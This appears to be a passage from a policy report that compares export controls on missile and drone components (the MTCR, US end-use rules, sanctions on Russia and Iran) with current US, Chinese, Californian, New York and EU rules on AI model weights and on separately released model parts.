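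The rule sets no minimum payload and applies to peaceful rockets as well as missiles, so within D:4 countries it covers more systems than the MTCR's Item 1 threshold. Outside those countries, whether it applies depends on the weapon's purpose.

The Bureau of Industry and Security can also tell an exporter that it needs a licence for a particular shipment or customer because of an unacceptable risk. An official may do this by telephone, but must confirm it in writing within two working days. The lack of a notice doesn't excuse an exporter who knew about the use. When a firm applies for a licence, officials must refuse it if they find that the export would make a "material contribution" to the spread of the rockets or drones in question.

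### A cruise missile in a New Zealand garage

In 2003 Bruce Simpson, an internet developer living near Auckland, announced on his website that he would build a cruise missile at home. AFP's *New Zealand man building cruise missile in garage, posting details on Net* (2003) quotes him as saying that American military experts had challenged his claim that it could be done easily. He set a budget of 5,000 US dollars.

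Simpson ordered the electronics from ordinary online shops abroad. The deliveries took two weeks at most, and customs cleared them without questions, according to MacLeod in the New Zealand Herald. Simpson said that the imports "rang no alarm bells". A customs investigator declined to discuss the case but said that many goods are harmless by themselves and dangerous in combination, which is a problem for any list of controlled parts.

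The budget was Simpson's own figure, and it left out his labour and the four years he had spent developing jet engines. He also did not prove that the missile worked. He advertised for volunteers for a test flight, and the defence force refused to help. The case is good evidence that an individual could buy the parts legally and cheaply, but only weak evidence that he could have hit a target.

American companies had supplied some of the components. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the United States Congress, found that the companies had broken no law. At the time, Section 744.3 covered only 12 named missile projects and projects in 20 named countries, and only missiles that met the Item 1 threshold for both payload and range. Simpson, a private person in New Zealand building a small missile, met none of these conditions, so an American exporter could have known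 exactly what he was building and still have needed no licence.

Commerce Department officials told GAO that they had no legal recourse and would have to wait until Simpson misused the weapon. One explained that the rules assumed terrorists would not try to acquire arms in friendly countries. Another said that American export controls cannot fix defects in other countries' laws. The department rejected the word "gap" but agreed to review the rule. According to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Says Feds Lax in Countering Cruise Missile, UAV Threats*, the Commerce, Defense and State departments disputed GAO's findings at a hearing in March 2004.

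The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the rule in November 2004. It removed the list of projects and the payload threshold, and added the worldwide control on delivery systems for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. GAO counts its recommendation as implemented. Yet the new rule would probably not have covered Simpson either, because New Zealand is not a D:4 country and he said the missile was for testing his engines. Officials could have sent his suppliers a notice, but only if they saw an unacceptable risk that he would use the goods for a covered purpose.

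The EU's wording might have covered him. Article 4 refers to missiles "capable of" delivering chemical or biological weapons, whereas the American worldwide control refers to missiles "for" delivering them. Even a small missile might be capable of carrying such a weapon, so a European shop that knew about the project would arguably have had to report the order. But like "usable in" in the MTCR Annex, this wording also covers harmless goods, and applying it strictly would mean officials received reports about customers such as model aeroplane clubs.

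Under either law, the seller has to know what the part is for. Simpson had published his plans to an audience of hundreds of thousands, but a shop assistant packing a radio transmitter had no reason to look him up. Broader legal wording helps only if someone connects the order with the project, and that would be harder with a buyer who wanted to hurt people, because he would not have published his plans online.

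According to MacLeod's *Rocket man rejects Iranian offer to develop his pulsejet*, the tax authorities ended the venture by bankrupting Simpson over unpaid taxes, which wrecked a deal with an American firm to develop his engine. Simpson said American pressure on his government was to blame, but the tax department rejected his complaints.

An Iranian firm with links to the missile industry had also approached Simpson, who said New Zealand's intelligence service advised him against the deal. In *DIY Cruise Missile Shot Down* (2003) he also claims that officials had told him a few months earlier that he could export the same technology to Iran. Nobody else appears to have confirmed this. Both accounts could be true, since a government may lack the legal power to stop a sale it thinks unwise.

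### How often officials check

End-use controls depend on information that exporters and buyers have reasons to hide. American customs investigators told GAO that the government had to prove that an exporter both knew the law and intended to break it. They also complained that shipping documents rarely show what a component is for, and that inspectors are not engineers. By October 2003 the investigators had completed only two investigations involving drones. One found no violation, and the other led to prison sentences of 24 and 30 months for two people.

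Officials can also visit the buyer after delivery. GAO counted how often they did so for licences that the three departments had granted, or sales they had agreed, between 1998 and 2002:

| Department | Licences or items | Visits completed |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | 2,490 licences for missile-related dual-use goods | 29 |
| State | 786 licences for cruise missiles, drones and related items | 4 |
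| Defense | More than 500 cruise missiles | None |

Special teams made 24 of Commerce's 29 visits and found nothing wrong in 23 of the 24. Three of the State Department's four visits had unfavourable results, such as a buyer who could not confirm having ordered the goods. These figures do not measure the true rate of misuse, because the departments did not choose the visits at random. State may have checked deals that already looked suspicious.

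These visits also concerned licensed goods. When an unlisted part leaves the country without a licence, officials have no file on it and usually no reason to visit anyone. The figures therefore probably overstate how closely governments watch the parts that end-use controls are meant to cover.

GAO asked the departments to find out how widely buyers broke their conditions. Commerce made 34 further visits between June 2004 and June 2006, with largely favourable results, and revised its criteria for choosing cases. The State Department declined to make a full assessment, saying that GAO had shown no evidence of diversion. That reason is weak because the department had hardly looked for diversion itself.

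The United States now relies more on end-use controls for small drones. In August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) lifted national security controls from certain drones that can fly for less than three hours, up from an earlier limit of 30 minutes. It also lifted them from some of the drones' specially designed parts, which the bureau thinks add no significant military capability. Controls on military end uses and users still apply to the lower-endurance drones.

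### Missile programmes that supplier controls stopped or slowed

A control on parts can have three results. Denial means that the buyer never gets a usable part. Delay means that the buyer gets or makes one later than planned. Higher cost means that the buyer gets one on time but has to spend more money or assign engineers to work around the shortage.

The usual example of denial is Condor II, a missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked on in the 1980s. It was meant to carry about 500 kilograms some 1,000 kilometres. A network of European companies supplied much of the technology. In 1988 American agents arrested Abdelkader Helmy, a rocket engineer in California, over an attempt to send missile materials to Egypt, and Egypt soon withdrew from the project. Argentina cancelled its part in 1991 and joined the MTCR in 1993.

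Controls on parts clearly contributed to the end of Condor II, because the partners could not make everything themselves. But Argentina was also short of money, and its new president wanted better relations with Washington, which was pressing him to give the missile up. Iraq's missile work ended after its defeat in 1991 and the inspections that followed. It's therefore hard to say whether export controls alone would have ended the project.

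South Africa's case is similar. It abandoned its long-range rocket programme in the early 1990s and joined the MTCR in 1995, while it was dismantling apartheid and rejoining international organisations. The sanctions on India's cryogenic engine, by contrast, delayed the work but did not stop it.

North Korea and Iran also continued their missile programmes. North Korea developed missiles from Soviet designs and sold missiles and production technology abroad, which gave buyers such as Iran and Pakistan a supplier outside the regime. Dinshaw Mistry, a political scientist who compared national programmes in *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003), found that the regime had helped to end or restrain several programmes but had not stopped the most determined countries.

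Comparisons like this are weakened by the fact that the governments that gave up were often those that wanted something from the United States. Their willingness to stop may explain both their response to controls and their later MTCR membership. This is hard to correct for statistically because only a few dozen countries have tried to build long-range missiles. The MTCR also began in 1987, shortly before the Cold War ended, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute effects of the Soviet Union's collapse to the regime.

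GAO's report has narrower but more direct evidence. It found 14 cases in which American diplomats had asked a foreign government to stop a suspected transfer of cruise missile or drone technology:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Transfer halted | 5 |
| Partial success | 1 |
| Transfer not halted | 2 |
| Unknown or still in progress | 6 |

The diplomats fully succeeded in five of the eight cases with a known result. If none of the unknown cases fully succeeded, the rate falls to five in 14, or 36%. Stopping a transfer did not necessarily deny the buyer the item, since the buyer may have found another seller. Nine of the cases involved items on the MTCR list, and in six of these the government that Washington approached was an MTCR member.

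Sanctions had less visible effect. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States twice imposed sanctions for cruise missile exports, on 18 organisations in five countries, and a State Department official did not know whether any of the organisations had stopped the exports.

### Foreign parts in Russian and Iranian weapons

Since 2022, investigators in Ukraine have taken apart captured and crashed weapons and recorded the markings on their components. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in August 2022 that 27 Russian military systems contained at least 450 different kinds of foreign component, most of them from American companies. At least 80 of the 450 were subject to American export controls.

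That last figure is the most useful one for judging the controls. It means that about 18% of the component types were controlled. As far as the investigators could tell, Russian buyers had been able to order the other 82% without a specific American licence, so most of the foreign parts in those weapons are evidence of what the lists left out. The 18% are better evidence of evasion, though a licence requirement on a type of chip doesn't prove that a particular chip was exported illegally. Some had civil uses, and someone may have bought them with a licence or before the control began.

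Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, examined Iranian drones that Russia had used in Ukraine. In November 2022 it reported finding components from more than 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories. Companies based in the United States had made 82% of the components.

The Kyiv School of Economics and the Yermak-McFaul working group of sanctions specialists published the largest of these counts in January 2024. It covered nearly 2,800 foreign components found in Russian weapons. About 95% came from companies based in countries that had joined the sanctions, and 72% from companies based in the United States.

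"American" here means that the company has its headquarters in the United States. An American-brand chip may be made in Taiwan and reach Russia through a distributor in Hong Kong, without the company or the US government knowing about the final sale. The shares also count every component equally, so a drone with 50 cheap American chips and one Chinese engine would look overwhelmingly American, although the engine might be harder to replace.

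Investigators can examine only the weapons they recover, so their counts can't measure how much export controls prevented. If a chip shortage stopped a factory from building 200 missiles, those missiles left no wreckage to examine. A part found in wreckage proves that somebody obtained it, but not how long that took or how many similar orders failed.

Governments have used the findings to control goods that the regimes never listed. The European Union prohibits exports to Iran of specified goods that might help it make drones or missiles. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2023/1529* (2026) replaces the list of those goods and identifies them by customs code. Where only some goods under a code are covered, the list marks the code with "ex" and adds a description.

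This method takes some of the burden off exporters. Under Article 4, the seller of an ordinary electric motor has to know or suspect that it's for a drone. If the motor is on the Iranian list, the seller only has to know where it's going. The obvious way for a buyer to get around this is to give a false destination, so the hard part becomes finding out where the motor goes after its first delivery.

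### The Common High Priority List

The European Union, the United States, Britain and Japan drew up the Common High Priority List in 2023 to concentrate on the goods that Russia's weapons makers most needed from abroad. It relies heavily on what investigators found in the wreckage. The February 2024 version has 50 six-digit customs codes in four tiers. Tier 1 has four codes, all for integrated circuits. The lower tiers include other electronics, bearings, optical parts and the machines that make or test such goods.

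A customs code is much broader than an entry in the MTCR Annex. One code in Tier 1 covers processors and controllers, from those in missiles to those in washing machines. The list can be this broad because it is aimed at one destination. All four governments already restrict exports of the goods to Russia, so the list's main purpose is to help exporters, banks and customs officers identify which sales to third countries to examine for signs of resale. Since March 2024, the EU has also required its exporters to put a clause forbidding resale to Russia into most contracts for these goods.

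The Kyiv researchers used trade records to estimate the effect on imports. They found that Russia imported $8.77 billion of "battlefield goods", a category that matched the list at the time, in the first ten months of 2023. This was only 10% less than before the invasion. Imports of a wider group of components that matter to military production fell by about 29%.

A fall of 10% looks like failure, but it's a fall in value, and value combines price with quantity:

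change in quantity = change in value ÷ change in price

If Russia spent 90% of what it had spent before, it got 90% of the goods if prices had not changed, but only about 69% (0.90 ÷ 1.30) if prices were 30% higher. The same trade figure is therefore consistent with either a modest shortage or a serious one.

The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies reported in 2025 that Chinese exporters had raised their prices to Russia for goods under Western export controls by an average of 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for the same kinds of goods sold to other countries. This suggests that prices for Russian buyers rose about 72% relative to prices for buyers elsewhere (1.87 / 1.09).

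This is the clearest evidence that the controls raised costs, since the comparison with other buyers removes inflation and most changes in China's own costs. But prices in trade data are averages within a customs code, so they also rise if Russia starts buying better machines from China because it can no longer get European ones. Some of the increase may come from financial sanctions rather than controls on parts, because banks were afraid to handle Russian payments. The exporters may also have charged more because their Western competitors had left.

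The effect of an 87% price rise depends on the parts' share of the weapon's cost. If a drone costs $50,000, including $5,000 for controlled electronics, the rise brings its cost to $54,350, and a budget of $50 million buys about 920 drones instead of 1,000. If the electronics were half the original cost, the same budget would buy about 697. Controls that work by raising prices therefore do less against cheap drones with a few common chips than against weapons full of specialised electronics.

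Russia launched far more long-range drones at Ukraine in 2025 than in 2022, which fits this reasoning. A country at war can also divert money from other uses, and it may pay very high prices for essential parts.

### Whether a control has failed when the parts still arrive

Critics of component controls can argue as follows:

1. The controls are meant to keep certain parts out of an adversary's weapons.
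2. Investigators keep finding those parts in the weapons, including parts that the controls covered.
3. The controls have therefore failed.

The usual reply is that the first premise is wrong. Officials often say that they mean to make weapons slower and more expensive to build, and a chip that arrived late at twice the price is consistent with success by that standard. The price data for Russia support this reply. The history of missile programmes does too, since delay is sometimes valuable by itself. If a government delays another country's programme by ten years, that country may have a different leader by then.

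This reply is too easy to make, because whatever investigators find in the next drone, a defender can say that the drone would have been cheaper without the controls. To avoid this, a government would have to state beforehand how much delay or extra cost it expects, and for which weapon. The critics' second premise also has a problem, because most of the component types in the 2022 count were not controlled. Their argument is stronger for parts made after 2022, when the sanctions covered nearly all such exports to Russia.

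Data on the gap between a chip's manufacture and the weapon's assembly could narrow the disagreement. Many chips carry a code for their date of manufacture, and investigators can sometimes tell when a factory assembled the weapon. If the gap grew from six months to 18 after the controls took effect, the controls would probably have caused delay. If weapons from 2026 contained chips from early 2026, it would be hard to claim such a delay. Investigators would need to compare similar weapons, because a factory with a large stock of old chips can have a long gap even if it has no trouble buying new ones.

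Researchers could learn more from prices by comparing goods just inside the Common High Priority List with similar goods just outside it. Suppose the price of a listed connector rises by 60% for Russian buyers after the listing, and the price of a similar unlisted one rises by 25%. Problems with banks and transport affect both, so the listing would account for about 35 percentage points of the 60% increase. This could understate the effect, because buyers who switch to the unlisted connector push up its price too.

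Denial is the hardest to observe. It would show up as cancelled orders, redesigns that replaced a good part with a worse one, or factories that missed their production targets, and most of this information stays inside the weapons programmes. After the 1991 war, inspectors in Iraq could read such records and question the engineers. For Russia and Iran, outsiders have to infer shortages from wreckage, for example when a newer missile has a less capable chip than an older one of the same type. This is fairly good evidence that the first choice had become unavailable or too expensive, but it doesn't show how much worse the missile became.

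## Published information and AI model weights under current rules

Controls on parts can raise a buyer's costs as long as someone has to sell or ship the part. But export control regimes generally stop controlling technology and software once anyone can get them. This exemption matters most for open releases of AI models, where a developer posts the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its outputs) for anyone to download.

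### When information leaves control by becoming public

The MTCR does not control technology "in the public domain", meaning technology made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright doesn't count as a restriction, so a commercial textbook on rocket nozzles qualifies even though readers may not copy it.

The exemption for software is narrower. It covers only general-purpose, mass-market software that is either in the public domain or on sale to anyone from stock. If an engineer posted a program that coordinates a missile's stages, the program would probably stay controlled, while a manual explaining the same method would not.

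The Annex has no entry for model weights, so they could count as either software or technology. A computer runs them much as it runs a program, but they are also tables of numbers, and the Annex counts tables and algorithms as technical data. If a laboratory trained a model solely to design re-entry vehicles and then posted it online, the posting would free the weights from control if officials classed them as technology, but probably not if they classed them as software.

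The exemption also starts only at publication. HEECA's *When are items "decontrolled"?* (2022), a guide for British universities, warns that an intention to publish does not free research data from control, so a researcher who sends controlled data abroad before the paper appears may break the law. The guide adds that the exemption never covers physical goods. Publishing a valve's drawings therefore frees the drawings but not the valve, though in the United States the valve itself can leave control if it comes to be used in civil products.

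### What counts as published in the United States

The American equivalent is section 734.7 of the EAR, and eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* gives the text in force in August 2026. Unclassified technology or software is "published" once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Posting it on a public website is enough. Published material is not subject to the EAR, so the control list and most end-use controls do not apply to it.

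The American rule applies at an earlier stage than the British guidance, because it also covers manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that an author sends to foreign co-authors, journals or conference organisers, provided the author intends them to become public if accepted. The same paragraph covers "some other representation of knowledge", which could plausibly include model weights.

Whether an "open" model is published depends on its licence. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone pass them on, so that model clearly counts as published. But Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that open weights do not always come with unrestricted rights to modify and redistribute a model. A licence that forbids certain uses but allows free copying probably still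 meets the definition, since it restricts use rather than dissemination. A developer has not published the weights if it gives them only to approved researchers who agree not to share them.

The first of the EAR's two exceptions concerns encryption. A published encryption program stays under the EAR unless its source code is also public and the developer has notified the government of any non-standard encryption it uses.

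The second exception covers files for making certain firearms, or their frames or receivers. These files stay under the EAR even after someone posts them online, if they are ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. The rule is stricter for a file that a machine can use immediately than for a description that a person has to interpret. It also covers files for a single component, since a frame or receiver is only part of a gun. Model weights resemble the machine-ready files because a user can run them without understanding them, but the EAR have no similar exception for weights.

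### The January 2025 control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced the first American export control on AI models. The bureau had to decide which part of a model to control. A developer first designs the model's architecture, which is its arrangement of mathematical operations, and writes it in code. At this stage the model's outputs are largely meaningless. Training then adjusts the weights until the outputs become useful.

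The bureau chose to control weights because architectures and supporting code are often public, or are easier to reverse engineer than new weights are to train. It also expanded its controls on the chips that developers need for training. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, cautions that other components of a model, such as training data, are important too. Controlling weights is still reasonable if the aim is to restrict the component that is most expensive to replace.

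The new list entry was ECCN 4E091, in which the "E" stands for technology. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the entry covered a model's weights if developers had used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model, counting any later fine-tuning. Licence applications for most destinations faced a presumption of denial, much as applications to export Category I items do under the MTCR.

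There were three exclusions:

- Published weights were not controlled.
- An unpublished model built on published weights was not controlled if the additional training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.
- An unpublished model was not controlled if it had taken fewer operations to train than the largest model with published weights.

The results for some invented models show how these worked together. Assume at first that the largest published model took 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations:

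| Unpublished model | Total operations | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| The same model, after a rival publishes one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | No |
| The largest published model plus 8 × 10²⁴ operations | 1.03 × 10²⁶ | No |
| The largest published model plus 2 × 10²⁵ operations | 1.15 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Under the second row, a developer anywhere in the world could remove every smaller closed model from control by publishing a larger one. The reasoning was presumably that a foreign buyer has little need to steal a closed model if a better one is freely available. But the rule compared models only by training operations, and a closed model trained more efficiently could be more capable than the published one.

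The entry also applied to model weights produced outside the United States. According to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), a Chinese company that had trained a covered model on controlled chips would have needed an American licence to transfer it to another company inside China. The rule for foreign-made weights included fine-tuned copies and quantized copies, which store each number less precisely to save memory.

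Whether a piece of a model needed a licence would have depended on where the piece came from. If a developer had split a covered model's weights into two files and sent them separately, each file would still have contained weights from that model, so both would probably have needed a licence. A network that someone had trained separately would have been assessed against the threshold on its own. An adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour, is harder to classify. Training it might take very little computation, but it is useless without the underlying model, and the entry counted later training towards the model's total.

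No exporter ever had to comply with the framework. Compliance was due from 15 May 2025, but that month the bureau announced that it would not enforce the framework and planned to rescind it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The formal rescission, which removed 4E091 and its rule on foreign-made weights, took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The bureau had said in January 2025 that it knew of no model that met the criteria. The entry therefore shows how such a control can be drafted, but there is no evidence of how it would have worked.

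### Controlling a named model by letter

The United States can still restrict a model even if no control list entry covers it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter that required an export licence before any foreign person could use its new AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the letter relied on the main export control statute and on the EAR's controls on military-intelligence end uses. A second letter two weeks later exempted certain trusted partners. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions.

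The letter controlled access to two named products, so the department did not need to define a model, a component or a threshold. This approach is quick, but other developers cannot tell from the letter how the rules apply to them. It also worked only because Anthropic held the weights and could switch off access. Paul, Weiss, an American law firm, notes that orders issued after release will not always succeed, particularly with open-source models.

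### China's draft of October 2026

China has proposed a control that would cover more of a model than 4E091 did. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published 40 proposed additions to the country's catalogue of restricted technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the licensing rules had not taken effect by then.

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft covers the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three criteria:

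- at least 10²⁶ training operations
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten in public evaluations, on overall performance or on a narrower measure such as safety or training efficiency.

Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture design, and methods for speeding up training and use. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a briefing by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, advises companies to check whether they supply any of these separately, even if they never deliver a complete model. Of the AI rules, this one comes closest to the MTCR's practice of listing subsystems, software and know-how alongside the missile, but it covers the pieces only because the whole model meets a criterion.

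According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶ operations, and the largest used roughly 2 × 10²⁵. Four had more than two trillion parameters. A developer chooses how many parameters a model has, so it could stay just below the two-trillion limit, as missile suppliers can stay just below a limit on total impulse. The ranking criterion is harder to plan around, though rankings often differ on which models are best.

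The draft would also restrict the export of models trained on "important data", a legal category in China, and prohibit the export of those trained on "core data", even if the data stays in the country. A model trained on important data can be exempt if that data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets other conditions. Important data that is lawfully available to the public is also exempt.

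The draft is broad, but it would restrict open release only lightly. The commerce ministry told reporters that the control would not cover technology already public through open-sourcing or academic papers, and its answers are reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). New open-source releases would receive automatic licences. The control also would not cover access through a website, an app or an API, which lets customers' programs send requests to a model on the developer's computers.

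Exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies, including licences that let foreigners use a model's weights. This requirement took effect on 16 October. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing.

### California and New York

Export rules govern who may receive a model. U.S. state laws instead place safety duties on the developer, but their drafters face the same problem of defining what the law covers.

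California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closest to a rule on combining parts. It defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model. The bill's definition of a "covered model derivative" included unmodified copies, copies with less fine-tuning, and "a copy of a covered model that has been combined with other software".

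Before release, the developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers of open models objected that they could not foresee what others would combine with their weights. The bill partly addressed this objection by excluding harm from a combination to which the covered model had not materially contributed. For example, a developer would not have been responsible if someone connected its covered model to a program that could already disable a power grid by itself.

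This definition included anything a user built with a large model but excluded combinations of small models, which contained no covered model and so could not be derivatives.

Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, and it has applied since January 2026. It has no category of derivatives. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one that is broadly trained and adaptable) that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. This total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, and must report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, which covers how they protect unreleased weights.

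SB 53 still refers to combination in its definition of "deploy", which includes making a frontier model available to others for "combination with other software". A developer therefore can't avoid the duties by releasing its model for others to build into their products. But the duties apply only if the model is above the threshold before anyone combines it with anything else.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered smaller models if a developer had spent more than $5 million making them by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

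Unlike the EAR, which stops controlling model weights once they are published, none of these laws exempts a model because its weights are public. Under SB 53, publishing a frontier model's weights is a form of deployment and carries legal duties.

### Modified models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which display significant generality and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have additional duties, and the Act presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers that publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under an open licence are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

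The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with duties of its own. The indicative test is:

training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a company that modifies it becomes a provider once the modification uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Its duties then cover only the modification, so it would document its own training data but not the original developer's. If the company can't find out how many operations the original training took, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold.

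The test measures how much effort a change takes, not what the change does. A small, well-chosen change can add a new ability, such as reading images, with much less than a third of the original effort.

### Three developers, three pieces

Suppose one company releases a vision encoder, which turns images into lists of numbers, and a second releases a language model. A third releases a joining layer, a small network that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. A user who downloads all three has a model that can answer questions about images. The invented figures are:

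| Piece | Training operations |
|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Language model | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Joining layer | 1 × 10²² |
| Total | about 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

Each piece is below 10²⁶, but the total is above it. Dividing every figure by ten gives the equivalent example for the EU, whose threshold is ten times lower. The example also assumes that the pieces have fewer than two trillion parameters in total.

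| Text | Result for the three pieces | Does it cover adding them together? |
|---|---|---|
| EAR rule on published material | Outside the EAR once posted | No, because the total is irrelevant |
| ECCN 4E091 (withdrawn) | Not controlled | Only for further training of a published model |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No covered model, so no derivative | Only if one piece is already a covered model |
| SB 53 | No frontier model | Silent on pieces from separate developers |
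| RAISE Act | No frontier model | Apparently silent as well |
| EU AI Act and guidelines | The language model is general-purpose, without presumed systemic risk | No explicit test for joining models |
| China's draft | No piece meets the numerical criteria | Apparently silent, but a joined model could qualify by its ranking |

The withdrawn American entry is clearest for a company that keeps the joined model to itself. If the encoder and language model are both published, the company has added only 10²² operations, a thousandth of the 10²⁵ that the entry allowed. But the exclusion referred to building on one published model, so it may not have covered a joined model, which builds on two.

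SB 53 does not specify whether the encoder's training counts toward the combined model's total. One could call the joining layer a "material modification" of the language model, but that adds only 10²² operations to the language model's 9 × 10²⁵. The encoder's training is neither the language model's original training nor a modification of it. The Act also defines a frontier developer by the computing power that developer has used itself, and none of the three developers has used enough to qualify.

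Under EU rules, the developer of the joining layer does not become a provider by modifying the language model, because training the layer took far less than a third of the computation used to train that model. The encoder alone is probably not a general-purpose model, since it produces neither text nor pictures. The AI Act's preamble counts computation across the activities that improve a model before deployment, so the Commission could argue that a joined model's total includes the computation used to train both networks. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, including the kinds of input it accepts. Both approaches apply only if someone supplies the joined model, and here only the user has assembled it.

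Part of the difficulty is the definition of "model". *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) defines an AI model as a trained neural structure, and an AI system as one or more models combined with other software. On those definitions, each of the three pieces is arguably a model and the assembled product a system, so a threshold for models may never apply to the product. To close loopholes, the same paper proposes that a "developer" can include several legal entities in formal partnership. That would cover three companies with a contract between them, but not a stranger who trains a layer to join two networks already online.

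For hardware, regulators have written a rule that counts separate pieces together. The American data-centre rule of November 2026 applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, the performance measure used for AI chips. That limit equals 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 each. According to Holland & Knight, it applies to one site or to several "linked data centers" that operate as a single pooled resource. Two sites linked this way, with 1,500 such chips each, therefore count as one facility with 14.4 million units, which is above the limit.

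## Applying the export-control concepts to parts of an AI model

No law in force clearly counts the separately released parts of a model together, but the export-control concepts for missile parts suggest several ways to write one that does. How well each approach would work depends on which parts developers can release separately and how much each part can do by itself.

### The parts a developer can release separately

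| Model component | What it does | Useful alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Turns images, sound or other input into lists of numbers | Yes, for searching or sorting images, but it can't write an answer |
| Base language model | Predicts the next piece of a text, which lets it write and answer questions | Yes, for many tasks |
| Joining layer | Converts an encoder's output into a form that a language model can use | No |
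| Adapter | Changes an existing model's behaviour through a small set of added weights | No |
| Single expert | Handles some of the input in a model that divides its work among many sub-networks | Rarely |
| Reward model | Scores a model's answers so that training can favour the better ones | Yes, for ranking answers |
| Training code | Runs the process that sets the weights | Only with data and chips |
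| Training data | Provides the examples a model learns from | Yes, because people can read and search it |

A mixture-of-experts model contains a small router that sends each piece of the input to a few of the model's experts. An expert taken out of an ordinary model of this kind does almost nothing by itself, but some developers now train experts separately so that other people can add them to a model later.

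Joining layers and adapters fit the BIS definition of a component well, since they are useless without a larger model. A base language model is closer to an end item, because people use it without adding anything.

### How other authors have compared export regimes with AI controls

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has published what is probably the closest comparison. In it, Kolja Brockmann points out that algorithms, training data and trained models could all count as either software or technology under the Wassenaar lists. For software, the usual test is whether it was specially designed or modified for a listed item. For technology, the test is whether it is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance.

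Brockmann then applies these tests to the stages of building a model. Basic learning algorithms have so many applications that they would rarely count as "required", even for a controlled model. Training data is different because people select, label and structure it, and each of these steps reveals more about what the finished model is for. Many arms manufacturers commission their own data sets, which makes classification easier. But some manufacturers may also use off-the-shelf general models, and Brockmann accepts that controls can't cover all of those without seriously disrupting ordinary trade.

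Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) doubt that controls on AI components make sense. *Mind the Gap* argues that AI systems contain no distinctive software or hardware that a government could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing. In their view, only what the systems learn is distinctive, so controls should concentrate on training data, especially personal data that could help armies find targets. This is a good argument against controlling training code or a standard network design, but a weaker one against controlling trained components, because the paper also describes models as primarily a representation of their training data. An adapter trained on secret radar recordings would be distinctive by the paper's standard, even if its code were ordinary.

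Much of the literature applies the comparison to chips rather than to parts of a model. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) considered controls on software, algorithms, data sets and chips, and favoured controls on chipmaking equipment. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that export controls work reasonably well on material, traceable goods, and that model weights are more like encryption software than centrifuges. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement as analogues for a regime built around chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a comparison with controls on chemical weapons precursors, the ingredients needed to make the weapons.

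The precursor comparison is also an argument about components, but its ingredient is computing power. Controlling computing power suits the training of a large model from scratch, but it does little about someone who downloads finished components and joins them, because joining them can take very few chips.

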